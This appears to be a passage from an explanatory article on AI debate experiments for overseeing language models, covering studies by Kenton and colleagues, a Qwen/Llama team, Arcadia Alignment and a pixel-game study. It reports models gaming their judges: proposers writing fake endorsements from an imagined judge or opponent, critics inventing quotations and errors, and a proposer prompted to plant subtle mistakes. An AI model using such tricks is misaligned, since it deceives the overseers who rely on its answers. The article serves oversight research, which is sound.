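The critic added 2.1 points, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge's feedback and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The four debate runs also had different word limits or prompts.

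The critic made more difference than the peak accuracies suggest. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer with an answer key could stop training when accuracy peaked, but debate is meant for tasks without one.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Then

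MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 60 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 75% and an MCC of 0.38. If it instead accepts 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 71%, but its MCC falls to 0.15. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and took much longer to fall with one.

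Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an approving opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary types nine numbered letters, always taking the newest from the top of the pile. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, and answered 2⁷ = 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it after typing some of the others. The proposer's argument included made-up remarks in which an opponent found no flaws and a judge praised the logic,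 and the real judge accepted the answer.

A fake endorsement works on almost any question, whereas the danger in the earlier incentive model was that a debater would learn which particular questions it could win with a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When the judge provided the reward, the model did nearly as well on new problems as on its training problems. When the reward came from the answer key, the gap between the two was much larger. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model rewarded for a trick on a few problems could learn to use it everywhere.

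### The critic's instructions and its reward

In some debate runs, the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and in others to argue against every solution. Both critics behaved the same way after training. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because their reward favoured attacking solutions.

Some of the attacks were useful. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It calculated a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that at this limit the relevant equation has only one real solution, but the problem needs three. The judge rejected the answer. The critic also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but seldom a majority.

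The critic had a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Stable debate training therefore depends on a restriction that the researchers found by trial and error. An answer key helped them see what had gone wrong. Without one, a developer could still notice that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but might not know whether the solutions were bad enough to explain this.

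Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the weaker judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

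In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, since users will see only the proposer's answer. But the model they keep also played the critic, so it has practised misleading a judge. They leave the effect of debate training on deception outside debates to future work.

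### Draws and truthful persuasion

A critic that doesn't have to attack would avoid much of this practice. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues allowed debates to end in a draw, which removes some of the pressure to object. This worked no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. The same was true of a fixed critic that did not train alongside the proposer. They mention these tests only briefly, so the results are weak evidence against draws in general.

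They also tested whether a critic could learn to argue for the truth. They stopped training the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic in two ways:

- In one version, the critic decided whether each solution was correct and earned a reward for being right. It learned to do this reasonably well.
- In the other, the critic earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones. It improved only slowly.

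The model could therefore learn to recognise a right answer more easily than to convince the judge of one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

This is discouraging for designs that let the critic agree. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge checks its claims. Training seems able to give the critic that knowledge, but an honest critic also needs a judge that will act on it.

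Letting the judge compare two self-chosen solutions without a critic did not help either. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw only one solution, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness.

### A proposer told to give wrong answers

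Kenton and colleagues next instructed the proposer to deceive the judge by solving each problem correctly in its private reasoning, then planting a subtle mistake that changed the final answer. Its reward still depended only on the judge's verdict.

At first the proposer followed its instructions clumsily, making unexplained leaps and sometimes revealing the instructions. As training continued, it began solving the problems instead of following the instructions. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, both with and without a critic.

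Roger's case for open consultancy predicts this result, at least while the truth is easier to defend. With the weaker judge and no critic, the deceptive proposer spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions. It then began to exploit the judge, as the ordinary proposer had.

The proposer could drop the false answers because only its prompt required it to keep them. A debater assigned a false answer would have had to keep defending it.

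Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild stress test. A model that deceives only because it was prompted to may easily stop. They did not test a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training.

In another run with the weaker judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well, by defending wrong solutions and inventing errors in correct ones. The critic still invented errors after training, and the judge became less reliable. Even so, the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

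### Better answers from a worse judge

A concurrent experiment by another team found a similar difference between the proposer's progress and the judge's. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. As in the DeepMind study, one model played both proposer and critic, and the proposer chose its own answer. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and Qwen in others.

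When Llama was the judge, debate produced more accurate proposers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training with the answer key. When Qwen was the judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because Qwen could already assess these solutions almost perfectly.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, where it spoke twice, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer kept improving even though the Llama judge rejected more and more correct solutions and its verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps.

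The training method compared each solution's score with the average score of eight attempts at the same problem, so criticism that lowers every score equally has no effect on what the proposer learns. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming that 80% of the solutions are right.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | Advantage of a right solution |
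|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic turns harsh | 90% | 60% | 80% | 30 points |
| Afterwards | 35% | 5% | 47% | 30 points |

The judge is now wrong more often than right, but the proposer still gains as much from being correct. Criticism becomes a problem when it shrinks the difference between what right and wrong solutions earn. If the critic wins every debate, both kinds of solution earn nothing and the proposer cannot learn from the verdicts. This may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

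The Qwen results are only suggestive, because the team ran each method only once and put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison method. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Qwen could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the team limited its responses to 768 tokens (roughly 500 to 600 words), which made it artificially weak. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit good solutions within that limit.

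### Choosing the most convincing sample

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training without changing any model. It generated many solutions to a question and picked the one the judge rated highest. Picking from a larger sample simulated more training.

The group wrote N = 50 solutions to each question and ranked them by the judge's score, with rank 50 the best. If a proposer draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the best, it ends up with the solution of rank k with probability

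(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top solution therefore has a 2% chance with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The critic does the reverse, choosing from 50 critiques of each solution the one that leaves the judge least convinced. Some debates also include a reply, chosen from 20. A full set of texts requires more than 50,000 model calls and costs about $500 per question.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and replies, with its private reasoning switched off to save money. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no". The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right at most 60% of the time.

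| | Programming | Visual puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking solutions the judge likes, no critic | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Little protection against exploiting the judge |
| Adding a critic | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Picking the most damaging critiques | Almost no further effect | Almost no further effect | Almost no further effect |
| Adding a reply | Helps | Helps | Hurts |

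On the programming questions and puzzles, Sonnet did worse when it wrote a similar amount of text thinking before it answered than it did with a critic, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra computing time. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate.

The third row is compatible with the DeepMind study, even though a fixed critic was no better than none in that study. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use a trick on every question, even one it almost never used at first, such as the fake endorsements. Picking the best of 20 samples cannot do this, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that spread between questions. A fixed critic might be enough until the proposer learns to defeat it.

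A follow-up by one of the researchers suggests another reason why fiercer critics added so little. Sampling many critiques and averaging the judge's scores helped a great deal because it reduced noise. Picking the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except on programming questions when the proposer could also reply.

One published example shows that a more damaging critique can also be wrong. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The critics tried the simplest branching case, three points in a row with the walker starting in the middle. The program's formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

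A weak critique miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the program had passed this test, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique miscalculated it as 4 and concluded that the program was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample. The program does fail on that input, but the critique persuaded the judge with a wrong number. A judge that can't do the calculation would have been just as persuaded if the program had given the correct answer, 5.

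### The pixel game under more pressure

A 2026 experiment reused the pixel game from 2018 but let the agent choose its answer. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares, and a small neural network judged the image from four of them. In the version without debate, a single adviser named a class, such as "7" or "shirt", and revealed the four squares that best supported it. In the debate version, an opponent chose two of the four squares to make the judge doubt that class.

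The researchers varied how hard the agents tried to win. An agent under low pressure picked squares at random, while one under full pressure played perfectly. At levels in between, an agent picked at random from its best few options. At every level, the agent named the class it expected to do best with the judge.

The table shows how often the class the agent named was correct, which is the accuracy a user would get by taking its answer. The researchers removed the simplest statistical differences between classes from the altered images.

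| Images | Random squares | Lone adviser, perfect play | Debate, perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Handwritten digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Objects and animals | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Objects and animals, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The lone adviser's answers became less accurate on every set as it got better at finding squares that misled the judge. Adding an opponent prevented most or all of this loss of accuracy. But perfect debate was never much better than random squares, so the opponent seems to have limited how much the judge was misled without adding much useful evidence.

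That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would face. On handwritten digits, a lone adviser then named the correct class 94.4% of the time, compared with at most 94.1% for debate. On the altered clothing images, the best debate version was ahead by less than one point. A lone adviser may therefore be enough if the judge has learned how advisers select evidence. The judges in the DeepMind study had no such training, which requires known answers.

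The researchers also tried letting the opponent choose its own class, as in the 2018 proposal. Each agent's goal was to have the judge score its class higher than the other's. When the first agent had named a strong answer, the opponent often did best by naming the same one, so neither could gain from revealing anything useful. The first agent's answer was right 94% of the time in these debates. A judge that saw only the squares was right 58% of the time, no better than with random squares.

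The incentive to reveal good evidence returned when the opponent had to wait until all four squares were visible before naming its class. The judge's accuracy rose to 88%, but the accuracy of the first agent's answers fell to the same level. When the judge could see the named classes, it learned to accept the first agent's answer in most cases, and the choice of rule made much less difference.

The Qwen experiment had a similar problem with language models. When two debaters each wrote a solution, they often produced essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about details. This is a practical reason recent experiments tend to use one proposer and one critic.

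### Final answers and missing comparisons

All four experiments used tasks with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find a persuasive falsehood harder to recognise in questions of value or taste, which have no calculation to check. They suggest using a stronger model to measure progress on such tasks while smaller models debate and judge.

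Judging only the final answer also limits what a critic can achieve in mathematics, because the answer can be right even when the reasoning has a real flaw. The judge may then have to solve the whole problem itself, which removes much of the benefit of debate. Lean proofs avoid this difficulty because one invalid step makes the whole proof fail.

These experiments compared self-chosen answers with and without a critic, so the two-point gain in the DeepMind study measures what the critic adds. None of them trained one model on assigned answers and another on its own answers under otherwise equal conditions, so they don't measure what a model gains from choosing its answer.

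Experimenters could fill this gap by training one copy of a model on assigned answers and another on chosen ones, as proposed earlier, and also comparing the two copies' accuracy on new problems. The copy trained on assigned answers might improve too, because looking for evidence on both sides could teach it some mathematics.
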